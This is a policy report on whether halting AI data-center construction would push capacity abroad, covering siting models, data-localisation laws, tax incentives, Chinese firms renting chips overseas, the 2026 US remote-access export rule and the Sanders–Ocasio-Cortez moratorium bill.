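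A construction halt differs from the mining ban because the developer can have new chips delivered to another country instead of moving installed ones. The delay depends on how soon a powered building is ready there. If an empty one is already available, the chips could be running within months. But if the developer has to build one, the one to two years that Qu and colleagues give for a very large data center is a better guide than the Bitcoin recovery.

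The mining case is less useful for predicting how much AI capacity would eventually reappear. Bitcoin pays out the same number of new coins whether or not China takes part, so other miners have a direct reason to replace the lost machines. AI has no such fixed reward. A shortage of AI computing would raise its price and encourage construction abroad, but some customers would buy less, and some of the blocked capacity might never be built.

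## Studies of what makes data centers move: power, taxes, data law and distance from users

Bitcoin miners can take their machines almost anywhere that has cheap electricity. A company that builds an AI data center also has to consider taxes, laws on its customers' data and the distance to its users. Researchers have studied each of these factors, mostly without construction halts in mind. Their results give some idea of how easily AI capacity could move, but none measures how much capacity a halt would push elsewhere.

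### Where moving would pay

Qu and colleagues modelled where companies should put new data centers if they could build in any country with spare power. They started from a map of 12,445 existing data center clusters and made projections to 2030 for 149 countries. Their 36 scenarios combine four growth paths from the International Energy Agency with nine climate policies. The slowest growth path, Headwinds, assumes weak investment and strong local constraints, and the fastest, Lift-Off, assumes rapid adoption of AI.

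For each scenario, the model looks for the set of sites with the lowest value of:

**yearly cost of the data centers + (penalty × capacity still waiting for power)**

The yearly cost includes electricity, operation and a share of the construction cost. That share depends on local prices and the return investors would demand in that country. Every site also needs enough water, land and fibre, and most of the work must be done within a set network delay of its users.

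The researchers first assumed that companies would stay near today's hubs and add power lines and generators there. In that case, 10% to 15% of the world's data center capacity would still be waiting for a connection in 2030. When the researchers let this capacity move, nearly all of it could open. Almost 90% of the capacity that moved came from the United States and Europe. In Headwinds, the United States accounted for 44.8%, the United Kingdom for 14.3% and France for 9.4%.

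Canada received 46.7% of the relocated capacity in the Headwinds scenario because it has hydropower, a cold climate and cheap land. Its share was lower in the Lift-Off scenario, at 29.3%, because higher demand used up suitable sites. The Nordic countries also began to fill up, and more of Europe's capacity went to the Middle East. Latin America was another main destination. The paper reports relocated capacity only as shares. Its figure of 34 to 67 GW is the new transmission capacity that relocation would make unnecessary, not the data center capacity that would move.

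Headwinds estimates that relocating cuts construction costs, excluding the computers, from $17.70 to $9.60 per watt, which saves about $8 billion on a 1 GW site. The saving is this large partly because the paper compares relocating with building a site at home that has its own power plant. A developer who could get an ordinary grid connection at home would save much less by relocating.

The model shows where moving would be profitable, not what companies have done. It assumes host countries accept the data centers, and it leaves out national security and restrictions on data. It even places some capacity in China, where American export controls would keep out the best chips. Canada and Norway could also decide they want less of this industry, as Malaysia did.

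If a government imposes a halt to protect the climate, the effect on emissions depends heavily on where the capacity moves. In the model, moving capacity from the United States to Canada cuts emissions by 54.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, while moving it from Europe to North Africa adds 16.8 million.

### Where AI computing is now

The countries that do best in the model had little AI computing when researchers last counted it country by country. For *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins surveyed six large American and Chinese cloud companies in October 2023. They counted cloud regions, which are groups of linked data centers around one city, and recorded which of Nvidia's AI chips customers could rent in each.

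Of 187 cloud regions, 101 offered these chips. China had 27 of those regions, the United States had 22, and the other 52 were spread across 28 other places. China's regions mostly had older chips. The H100, then the most powerful, was available in eight American regions and one in the Netherlands.

| Country | Share of relocated capacity in the Headwinds scenario (Qu and colleagues) | Cloud regions with AI chips, October 2023 (Lehdonvirta and colleagues) |
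|---|---|---|
| Canada | 46.7% | 2 |
| Norway | 17.8% | 0 |
| Sweden | 4.9% | 1 |
| Finland | 3.8% | 0 |

On the Arabian Peninsula, only Saudi Arabia had a region with AI chips, and those were an older type.

The census is three years old, and much of today's capacity has opened since. It also counts regions rather than chips, so a region with a few hundred chips counts the same as one with tens of thousands. It leaves out Google's own AI chips and the private clusters of companies such as Meta. Electricity use gives a broader picture, though it includes ordinary data centers. The United States accounted for about 45% of the world's data-center electricity use in 2024, China 25% and Europe 15%.

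Experts told Lehdonvirta and colleagues that cloud companies had put their most powerful chips in the United States because the first big customers for AI training were there. Developers in other countries could train their models in American data centers with little loss of performance, so there was less need to build elsewhere. The ability to train models from a distance has so far helped keep capacity in the United States, though it would also let capacity move abroad.

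Developers in Virginia have responded to local constraints by moving fairly short distances. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), by the state legislature's audit commission, JLARC, found that they were going to new counties as land became scarcer and local rules stricter in the north of the state. Seven localities without any data centers had recently approved campuses or were considering applications.

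### How much distance matters

A signal in optical fibre takes about 0.01 milliseconds to travel one kilometre and back. Qu and colleagues add 20% to the distance because cables don't follow straight lines. Their formula gives these approximate delays:

| Route | Straight-line distance | Round trip |
|---|---|---|
| New York–Montreal | 530 km | 6 ms |
| Frankfurt–Oslo | 1,100 km | 13 ms |
| New York–London | 5,570 km | 67 ms |
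| Los Angeles–Tokyo | 8,800 km | 106 ms |
| New York–Singapore | 15,300 km | 184 ms |

Real delays are often longer, because undersea cables make detours and the equipment along the route adds time.

Suppose a language model produces 80 tokens a second, where a token is a short word or part of a longer one. The model then takes five seconds to write a 400-token answer, which is about 300 words. If the user is in New York and the model runs in Singapore, the distance adds 0.18 seconds, or less than 4%. The first words would arrive slightly later, and the rest would follow at the normal speed.

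Training is even less sensitive to distance, because no user is waiting. The company must send the training data to the site, but using Qu and colleagues' figure for transmission energy, sending 60 terabytes of text would take only 3,600 kilowatt-hours, which a 100 MW data center uses in about two minutes.

Some services need to run close to their users. People in conversation usually leave only about a fifth of a second between turns, so a voice assistant that sent each reply from Singapore to New York would spend nearly all of that time on the network. The experts whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed gave voice assistants as an example of a service that companies should run near users. Some financial transactions, and robots that need constant instructions, are even more sensitive to delay.

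Delays also add up when a program makes many requests in sequence. An AI agent running in Singapore might query a database in New York 50 times during one task, with each request depending on the last answer. It would spend more than nine seconds waiting for the network. The company could avoid this by moving the database to Singapore too, if the law allowed it.

Qu and colleagues assume that 5% of computing has to stay local and that most of the rest can run anywhere within 100 milliseconds of its users. That limit includes 5 milliseconds for processing and works out at about 7,900 km. They assume no distance limit for a quarter of the work on AI servers. When they halved the 100-millisecond limit, the share of delayed capacity that still could not open rose by only about 3%, probably because the best hosts are near the largest markets: Canada borders the United States, and the Nordic countries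 are close to the rest of Europe. Network delay would therefore do little to stop leakage to Canada under an American halt, even for many interactive services.

### Laws that keep data at home

Many countries restrict the transfer of personal data abroad, which gives companies a reason to process it domestically. The best-known example is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography* (Kässi and Lehdonvirta, 2026) tests whether such laws lead companies to open more data centers in the countries that adopt them.

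The researchers used a language model to grade each country's law from 0, for no restriction, to 6, where a regulator has to approve every transfer, and checked a large sample of the grades by hand. They then used a commercial property database to count new data centers from 2010 to 2024. Sixty-three countries adopted a law at least as strict as the GDPR. The researchers compared the change in openings in those countries with the change in countries without such a law, including those that adopted one later.

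| Group of countries | Extra data centers per year after a strict law | Standard error | Yearly average before the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.83 | 1.25 | 2.3 |
| Richer half (by total GDP) | 1.20 | 0.34 | 3.0 |
| Poorer half (by total GDP) | −0.16 | 0.17 | 0.5 |

The estimate for all countries is too imprecise to show whether the laws had any effect. In the larger economies, however, data-center openings rose by about 40%, an increase unlikely to be due to chance. The increase was also clear in countries whose industries sell more directly to consumers and so probably handle more personal data. As a check, the researchers looked at cryptocurrency mining sites, which do not process personal data, and found no effect.

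Kässi and Lehdonvirta also calculate that the countries with strict laws would have had about 15% fewer data centers without those laws. That figure relies on the imprecise estimate for all countries, so it deserves much less weight than the result for larger economies.

Earlier studies had found that the GDPR led companies to use less computing. Both results can be true because of a composition effect: a company uses less computing in total but does a larger share of it at home. In Kässi and Lehdonvirta's model, the law requires a minimum domestic share, and domestic computing costs more than foreign computing. The average price is then:

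**average price = foreign price + (domestic price − foreign price) × domestic share**

Suppose foreign computing costs $1 a unit, domestic computing costs $1.20, and demand is inversely proportional to the square of the average price. If a new law raises the required domestic share from 20% to 50%, the average price rises from $1.04 to $1.10. Total use falls by about 11%, but domestic use more than doubles. If domestic computing were much more expensive, at $3 a unit, raising the required share from 50% to 80% would shrink total use so much that domestic use would fall too.

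A data law of this kind could reduce leakage from a construction halt. A bank that must keep its customers' records in a country cannot respond to a halt there by renting computers abroad, so it would have to pay more for existing space or use less computing. The GDPR restricts transfers out of the EU but not between its members, so a company that could not build in Dublin could still move the work to Frankfurt.

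The effect on AI training is probably weaker. Kässi and Lehdonvirta point out that advanced training needs specialised chips, which may not be available locally, so a country could gain ordinary data centers and still depend on foreign ones for its most advanced AI. They also counted sites, not megawatts, so a small server building counts as much as a vast AI campus. Neighbouring countries did not lose data centers when one country tightened its law, but the test could not detect losses farther away. It is therefore unclear whether the extra sites replaced capacity abroad or duplicated it.

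### What tax breaks show

Since 2010 Virginia has let qualifying companies buy servers, cooling equipment and generators for their data centers without paying sales tax. JLARC reported that this saved them $928 million in the 2023 financial year. The exemption now costs $1.9 billion a year, according to Cardinal News' *A state study found that data center tax break was Virginia's 2nd* (2026).

It is hard to establish how much investment depends on the exemption. JLARC's *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019) called it relatively effective, with a sizable influence. For the 2024 report, industry representatives unanimously told JLARC that letting the exemption expire in 2035 would hurt the state's ability to attract and keep data centers. They said companies would then build in Virginia only what was "absolutely necessary". George Mason University's *Data Center Academic Report*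 (2022) likewise reported that industry experts believed many developers would stop considering the state without the exemption.

Companies that save hundreds of millions of dollars have an obvious reason to give such answers. JLARC found it difficult to gauge the exact effect of letting the exemption expire, though it thought growth would probably slow and could eventually stop. About 90% of the industry in Virginia, measured by power, uses the exemption, but that doesn't mean 90% depends on it, because a company that would have come anyway will still claim it.

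Georgia's state auditors published a University of Georgia estimate that 70% of the state's data centers would have been built without its 2018 tax break, according to the Washington Examiner's *30% of Georgia’s data centers traced to 2018 tax break* (2025). An earlier study reached a different result, so the figure is not settled, but it is more useful than asking companies whether they value a subsidy.

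The effect may also depend on the type of data center. Site Selection's *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* puts state incentives at about 2% of construction investment for hyperscale campuses and 62% for colocation facilities, which rent out space. It concludes that power, land and fibre determine where hyperscale campuses go.

A rough calculation shows why a hyperscaler might put power ahead of tax. Virginia's sales tax is 6% to 7%, depending on the region. Epoch AI estimates that a 1 GW site holds $30 billion of computing hardware, so an exemption from the tax saves about $2 billion, and saves more each time the owner replaces the servers. But based on Epoch AI's estimate of yearly server costs, that hardware costs its owner about $7 billion a year whether or not it is running. A site that could power the same chips four months sooner could therefore be worth more than the tax break.

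These studies are only indirect evidence about a halt, because a company that loses a tax break can stay by paying the tax, but it cannot pay to build during a halt. If 30% of Georgia's data centers came because of a modest saving, their owners probably had other sites that were nearly as good and would likely use them if Georgia stopped construction. The owners of the other 70% preferred Georgia even without the tax break. Under a halt, they might accept a worse site or give up the project, and the tax study cannot show which.

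So 30% is closer to a minimum than an estimate of the leakage from a Georgia halt, and even that minimum assumes that other states have room. A national halt would close those states too, and a company's choice of Georgia over Tennessee for a tax break is almost no evidence of whether it would go to Norway.

Cardinal News argues that the only sure test is to end the exemption and see whether companies leave. Arizona's closed exemption may come close to that test, though the rush of applications just before the deadline will make the following years look worse than they otherwise would.

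### What slows a move

Data-center developers usually wait longest for a power connection, but the wait varies greatly between places. Qu and colleagues cite waits of five to seven years in Northern Virginia and more than a decade for some projects in the United Kingdom. A developer near the back of either queue might open sooner by starting again in a country with spare power.

Developers who generate power on site may also have to wait several years for gas turbines. Moving abroad would not shorten the wait much, because developers around the world are buying from the same few manufacturers.

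JLARC found that a single data center building takes only about 12 to 18 months to construct, though a full campus can take five years or more. A company that announces a 1 GW campus abroad might therefore have only a few hundred megawatts running two years later. Preparing sites in advance also saves time. Microsoft chose Mecklenburg County, in southern Virginia, mainly because the county had a suitable site ready when the company was looking. Many poorer parts of the state lack the flat land near high-voltage lines that large campuses need.

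Financing can rule out places that have plenty of power. Qu and colleagues excluded sites where the cost of capital was higher than the expected return. These were mainly in parts of North Africa, southern Latin America, West Asia and Eastern Europe. Suppose investors want a return of 8% in a safe country and 14% in a riskier one. For a 1 GW building that costs $9.6 billion and lasts 20 years, the higher rate adds about $0.5 billion a year in costs. For $30 billion of servers that last five years, it adds another $1.2 billion a year.

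The siting model leaves servers out of construction costs, so it probably understates how strongly investors would prefer safe countries. Owners can reduce the risk to servers by removing them if conditions worsen, but they cannot move the building.

Building a data center takes far more workers than running one. Company representatives told JLARC that a typical 250,000-square-foot building has about 50 full-time workers, while construction employs about 1,500 at its peak. Many of the construction workers are electricians and pipefitters, who take years to train. In Northern Virginia, they can move from one project to the next without leaving the area, and one electricians' union has expanded its apprenticeship classes from 300 to 500 people. A remote region with cheap hydropower would have to bring in much of this workforce, and several large projects arriving at once would compete for the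 same people.

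## Chinese AI firms that rent chips abroad: moving the work instead of the building

A company can avoid the delays of building a data center by renting space in an existing one. Several Chinese AI firms, which cannot freely import the best American chips, have trained models in rented space abroad. They faced a restriction on hardware, not construction, but theirs is the clearest case so far of companies moving computing work to other countries without building data centers there. In November 2026 the US government issued a rule to stop them.

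### Why export controls left renting open

American export controls apply to three acts: sending an item out of the United States, sending it from one foreign country to another, and transferring it to a different user or use within a foreign country. An item can be a physical good, software or technical information. A company in China that rents a chip in Malaysia receives none of these, because the chip stays in Malaysia.

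The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, used to take this view. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that the export rules did not cover the service of providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the rule did not expressly say whether this included chips that a foreign data center would rent to a Chinese company. The Biden administration's January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted such leases, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Chinese companies therefore appeared to be free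 to rent advanced chips abroad, although they were still not allowed to buy them.

### What the firms have rented

Most of what is known about this practice comes from anonymous sources. TechSpot reported in 2025 that people with direct knowledge had told the Financial Times that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. The firms had been moving this work abroad since April of that year, when Washington tightened controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. They usually leased capacity from non-Chinese operators. DeepSeek kept training in China, on Nvidia chips it had collected before the latest bans.

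Tencent has made at least two large deals to rent chips abroad, according to Financial Times reports relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*. In December 2025 the newspaper reported that Tencent would pay more than $1.2 billion to rent Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Japan and Australia through the Japanese operator Datasection. In October 2026 it reported that Tencent had leased about 100,000 chips in several of Oracle's Southeast Asian data centers for five years, at about $7 billion, or $1.60 per chip per hour, with 30% paid in advance. Neither Tencent nor Oracle commented. The Oracle lease's countries, start date and chip type are unknown, though the low price suggests older chips such as the H100.

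ByteDance was due to get computing power from Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company that planned to buy Nvidia chips to provide it. Bankers began reassessing the loans after the November rule, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. Aolani said it was working to stay compliant.

The firms said more once the rule threatened their plans. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China", regardless of when a company started leasing or building abroad, and that it would probably affect the training schedule for Tencent's next models. Alibaba said the rule could affect some of its data center expansion abroad. Both statements, reported in CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, are better evidence that the firms depend on foreign capacity than the anonymous accounts of particular deals.

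### Renting and smuggling

Smugglers bring the chips themselves into China without a licence, often with false documents. In August 2026 Taiwan indicted nine people over smuggling Supermicro servers to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*. Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns* reported in 2025 that Singapore had charged three men with fraud over the final destination of AI servers. Industry insiders told the Hindustan Times' source that China had built several large clusters with smuggled hardware, but that these fell far short of what Chinese firms needed for training.

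A company can rent chips in Malaysia without smuggling anything, and the Financial Times described the Oracle lease as legal under the rules of the time. BIS now disputes part of this, claiming in November 2026 that its 2023 rule had always covered chips exported on behalf of a Chinese company, including chips for a data center where that company used more than half of the computing power. It told companies that had broken the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls these claims contestable. Companies that relied on the agency's earlier advice have an obvious defence, but an operator that built a data center mainly for one Chinese customer may still face an investigation.

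### How much computing power is involved

BIS did not estimate how much computing power Chinese firms rent abroad, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). In October 2026, before the new rule, an American think tank called the Institute for Progress estimated that remote access could supply about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027, or about half as much as Chinese firms would have at home.

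Tencent's lease with Oracle gives some idea of the size of a single deal. If the chips use as much power as those in a standard Nvidia rack, 100,000 of them draw about 140 MW. That is an eighth of the capacity operating in Johor in the first half of 2026, although Oracle has not said that any of the chips are there. xAI needed the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s for Grok 4. Tencent could probably use only some of Oracle's chips for its largest model, because they are spread over several data centers.

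Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027, and Alibaba planned to spend more than that overseas, according to people quoted in The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. The companies did not respond to questions. Their budgets cover both buying and renting, so they don't show how many chips the companies planned to rent. It is also unknown how much of the foreign capacity is used for training, though TechSpot reported that Chinese firms increasingly run inference on domestic chips.

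### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) would let the Commerce Department control remote access to items under American export jurisdiction. The bill's text, printed in the Congressional Record (*Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), defines remote access as a foreign person's use of such an item over a network from a different location. The definition applies only if the commerce secretary decides that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

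The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, which already had a companion bill from Senator David McCormick. The House bill had not become law as of 18 November, according to WilmerHale. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

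In the House debate, Representative Bill Huizenga summed up the case for the bill: "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." The Commerce Department would have to write rules on which chips and customers needed a licence and who had to check customers, because the bill itself would not ban any lease or require any checks.

### The Commerce Department's rule

The Information reported in August 2026 that the department was drafting such a rule without waiting for the bill. One reason was that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had alleged that the Chinese firm Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers in Thailand. BIS (2026) announced the finished rule on 15 November. It took effect four days later, and the agency is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

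The seller of the chips or servers makes the first check. Before shipping to a data center outside the United States, it must find out whether the center provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China. Companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places also count. If the total is above the limit, the seller needs a licence.

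To show that it did not know of such customers, the seller must get information about the data center's own customer checks, including who owns or controls each customer. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if the data center can't or won't provide enough information, the seller has to resolve the problem before shipping, or BIS will presume that the seller knew.

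The data center must therefore screen its customers, and sometimes its customers' customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that a customer from a permitted country also counts if it trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. A data center that starts serving Chinese firms above the limit after its chips arrive needs authorisation too. One that was already doing so must get a licence by 17 February 2027. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content.

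BIS sets the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. National Law Review calculates that the limit equals 758 H100s or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s. 758 H100s draw only about 1 MW. If Tencent's 100,000 chips are H100s, their combined TPP is about 130 times the limit.

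The legal basis is uncertain. A lawyer at Baker McKenzie told The Information that it was "widely acknowledged" that the department could not regulate remote access. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the power. The agency has a stronger legal case when it refuses to let a seller ship chips to a particular data center, because those chips cross a border, than when the chips are already abroad. In that case it treats a change of customer as a "transfer", although the chips do not move and the same company still owns them.

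BIS also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that happen before. WilmerHale reads the wording as a sign that the government was divided over the rule, which could affect how firmly BIS enforces it.

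The rule does not apply to data centers inside the United States, because nobody has exported their chips. The bill's definition of remote access does not exclude them. Industry insiders told the Hindustan Times' source that Chinese companies were already looking for capacity in the United States and Europe through local entities without obvious ties to China. They said this would be risky and that large enough clusters would be hard to find.

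The rule seems to have had an effect in its first weeks. Daniel Nishball of SemiAnalysis expects it to end most remote access by Chinese AI labs. Reuters reported that the Chinese developer Z.ai had fallen behind on its next flagship model, and that Moonshot had warned its major releases could take more than a year instead of six months. Some of these delays may have other causes, and the large firms are still waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule.

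### What a cloud provider can see

Both approaches depend on know-your-customer checks, which banks already use against money laundering. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, called for cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but his administration's conditions for licensing some chip sales to China require the buyer to screen for unauthorised remote users (Federal Register, 2026).

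To bill a customer, a provider has to know how many chips the customer uses and for how long. It can also monitor how hard its hardware is working without reading the customer's code or data. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) concluded that this information would probably be enough to distinguish a large training run from inference and to estimate how much compute the run used. The table lists these findings alongside the questions the Commerce rule raises.

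| Question | Can the provider answer it without reading customer data? |
|---|---|
| Who is the customer, and who owns it? | Usually, from identity and company documents, if these are honest |
| How much compute did it use? | Yes, from billing and hardware records |
| Was it training a large model? | Probably, from patterns of hardware use |
| What kind of data did it train on? | No |
| Did it run a particular safety test? | No |
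| Is it training the model for someone else? | Not from hardware records |

The last question matters most for the new rule, because a Singapore company training a model for itself could look identical to the provider as one training the same model for a Chinese firm. The provider would have to rely on contracts, ownership records and the customer's statements. Heim and colleagues suggest that confidential computing, in which hardware protects data even from the provider, might one day let customers prove more about their work without revealing it. They also acknowledge that customers might try to disguise a training run, and that methods of classifying workloads need to become harder to fool.

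### Lost business, privacy and foreign suppliers

The first cost is lost business. Nvidia had reportedly already told cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, which one critic said would "definitely hurt business" (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). Oracle could lose a $7 billion contract if it does not get a licence.

For now, though, providers should be able to find other customers. Oracle said in September that 97.9% of its AI chips were in use and that customers were renewing contracts at prices 20% higher on average. Lau said in August that Tencent could resell its existing orders at a profit of more than 30%. Losses will probably be worse for a small operator such as Aolani, which planned its purchases around one Chinese firm, and for the whole industry if demand weakens. Every data center that buys the chips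 also bears the cost of the checks, even if it has no Chinese customers.

Privacy is a harder problem for the Commerce rule than for the scheme Heim and colleagues proposed. Their scheme would mostly use records that providers already keep, and would focus on customers whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more. The rule covers much smaller amounts of computing and requires data centers to share customer information with their chip suppliers. A cloud company may not want a supplier to know who its customers are, especially if that supplier also works with its competitors. An independent auditor could check the records and give the supplier only the result, if BIS accepted that.

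Customers could also switch to providers outside American control, which is a strong objection to a duty that binds only American cloud companies. A Chinese firm could rent the same Nvidia chips from a Malaysian company. Heim and colleagues concede that AI work will migrate unless many countries adopt their scheme. The Commerce rule is less vulnerable because it applies to American chips no matter who operates them. BIS could also impose trade restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Malaysia plans to make its data centers disclose their AI chip imports and power use.

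Chinese firms need different chips to escape the Commerce rule. Tencent may move as much as half of its Nvidia budget to domestic suppliers, and Alibaba and ByteDance are shifting some of theirs. DeepSeek is training its next flagship model on Huawei chips. Chinese manufacturers cannot yet meet the demand, and their chips are less powerful than Nvidia's best, so the rule will probably slow Chinese AI development for at least a year or two. In the longer run, the extra revenue could help Huawei and others catch up, which would give the United States less control over the supply of compute.

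### What renting means for a construction halt

A construction halt limits how much compute a country contains, but its companies can still use compute in other countries. Alibaba and Tencent could plan large models without having all the necessary chips in China, and a company whose country halts construction could do the same.

Renting can also cause new construction abroad. Aolani planned to buy chips because ByteDance would use them, and Tencent would pay Oracle about $2.1 billion in advance, which Oracle could spend on more capacity. Both deals are therefore closer to leakage than a short rental is.

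American firms need too much compute to rent almost all of it abroad, as a small country's firms could. If a national halt blocked the 33.8 GW that SemiAnalysis expects in the largest American markets in 2027, the roughly 17 GW due elsewhere could replace only half of it, even if no other customers used any. A sudden American halt would therefore reduce the compute available to American firms until other countries built more.

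Neither the bill nor the Commerce rule would stop those firms from renting abroad. The bill covers use by foreign persons, and the rule covers companies from Macau and the embargoed countries, so an American company could rent chips in Canada without breaching either. For a halt to limit AI development, a government would also have to restrict its own companies' use of foreign compute. It could require them to report what they rent and check the amounts against a foreign provider's billing records, but only if the provider cooperated. The United States can pressure a Malaysian data center because it needs American chips, but Ireland and Singapore have no comparable leverage over the foreign data centers their companies might use.

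## The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill: a national halt joined to an export ban

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would stop data-center construction across the United States and ban exports of AI hardware to any country without comparable safeguards. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 25 March. The export ban would restrict the chips that an American company would need to build abroad if it could not build at home.

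### What the bill would stop

The halt would apply to a site of any size if companies use it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. It would also cover any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or cools its hardware with liquid. A standard Nvidia rack draws more than 100 kilowatts, so almost any new AI building above 20 megawatts would qualify. The bill would count connected sites under common ownership as one site.

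Construction "may not commence or proceed" once the bill becomes law, so developers would have to stop work on unfinished buildings. Most local halts don't apply to such projects. By SemiAnalysis's figures, the bill would stop 22 GW of data-center capacity already under construction for 2027, except for any finished before it became law.

The bill also bars upgrades. It counts server racks as part of a data center, so replacing old servers with faster ones might be illegal even in an existing building. Existing data centers could keep running. The bill has no exemption for universities, hospitals or the armed forces.

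The energy secretary could issue subpoenas, carry out inspections and make future permits depend on compliance. The bill sets no fines for illegal construction and offers no compensation to owners of half-built sites, who would probably sue for it.

### What would end the halt

The halt has no end date. It would last until Congress passed one or more laws ensuring that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release;
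- workers share in the economic gains from AI, and government policies prevent it from displacing them;
- new data centers do not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment;
- affected communities can approve or reject each data center;
- new data centers receive no government subsidies and create union jobs.

One of those laws would also have to end the halt expressly. In *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing's Biggest Gift*, Lacalle (2026) calls this an open-ended ban because Congress has trouble agreeing even on a budget. The list is long, but it would not bind a later Congress, which could repeal the halt in exchange for weaker safeguards or none.

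### What the export ban covers

The ban covers semiconductors and any product that contains integrated circuits, including computers, networking equipment and storage systems. Unlike existing controls on AI chips, it sets no minimum performance level. But it applies only to hardware for an AI data center or for training or running AI models at scale, so a manufacturer could still ship laptops to a school.

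The bill's export ban does not cover remote access or model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. An American company could therefore send a finished model abroad and run it on chips already there.

To receive exports, a country would need laws "comparable" to those that would end the American halt. Noor, in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, notes that the ban would cover China, but the same wording applies to Canada, Japan and Norway. Probably no country qualifies today. The European Union's broad AI law does not require government approval for most AI products before release, and nothing in EU law gives every community a veto over data centers.

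The bill does not specify how many of the safeguards a country must have or who decides whether they are comparable. The commerce secretary, who would enforce the ban, would probably make that decision. A lenient secretary could accept the EU's laws, while a strict one could reject almost every country for subsidising data centers.

The export ban would also outlast the halt. If Congress passed its safeguards and construction resumed in Ohio, Malaysia still could not receive the hardware until it passed comparable laws.

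### A blocked project moves to Malaysia

Suppose an American company is building a 100 MW AI data center in Ohio when the bill becomes law. It stops work, finds a site in Johor, Malaysia, and orders new Nvidia chips. Nvidia designed the chips in California, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Another company there assembles the servers and ships them directly to Malaysia, so the chips never enter the United States.

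The bill does not prevent the company from constructing the building in Johor, but its hardware ban covers "export, reexport, or in-country transfer". A reexport is a shipment between two foreign countries, such as Taiwan and Malaysia. The bill takes its definitions from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which applies them to items under American export jurisdiction. The ban therefore applies to the servers only if American law already covers chips made in Taiwan or the Commerce Department extends it to them.

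American law can cover them through the foreign direct product rule, which extends export controls to some goods made abroad with American technology. There are several versions of the rule, but each has two basic conditions:

1. A company made the item directly from specified American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment is itself a product of such technology.
2. The item is going to a specified destination, user or use.

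TSMC's AI chips should meet the first condition because chip designers rely on American software and TSMC's factories use American equipment. In 2020 the United States used a version of the rule to stop TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei, and in 2022 it wrote another version to keep advanced AI chips out of China.

The Malaysian project probably meets the second condition too. Morrison Foerster explains that advanced AI chips have needed a licence to go to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil since 19 November 2026. The requirement covers reexports, and it would achieve little if it excluded chips made in Taiwan.

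For now, the American company would not need that licence. The November rule exempts recipients with an American headquarters or parent, although they must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The bill has no such exemption. If it became law, the Commerce Department would have to prohibit the shipment, and the company's building in Johor would get no new chips.

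The result is less certain if the company chooses Norway. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that before November the United States required licences to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, and to any company headquartered in China or another restricted country, wherever the company operated. Norway and Canada were not on the country list, and the November rule did not add them. A shipment from Taiwan to an American company in Norway may therefore fall outside the current foreign direct product rule, and so outside the bill's ban.

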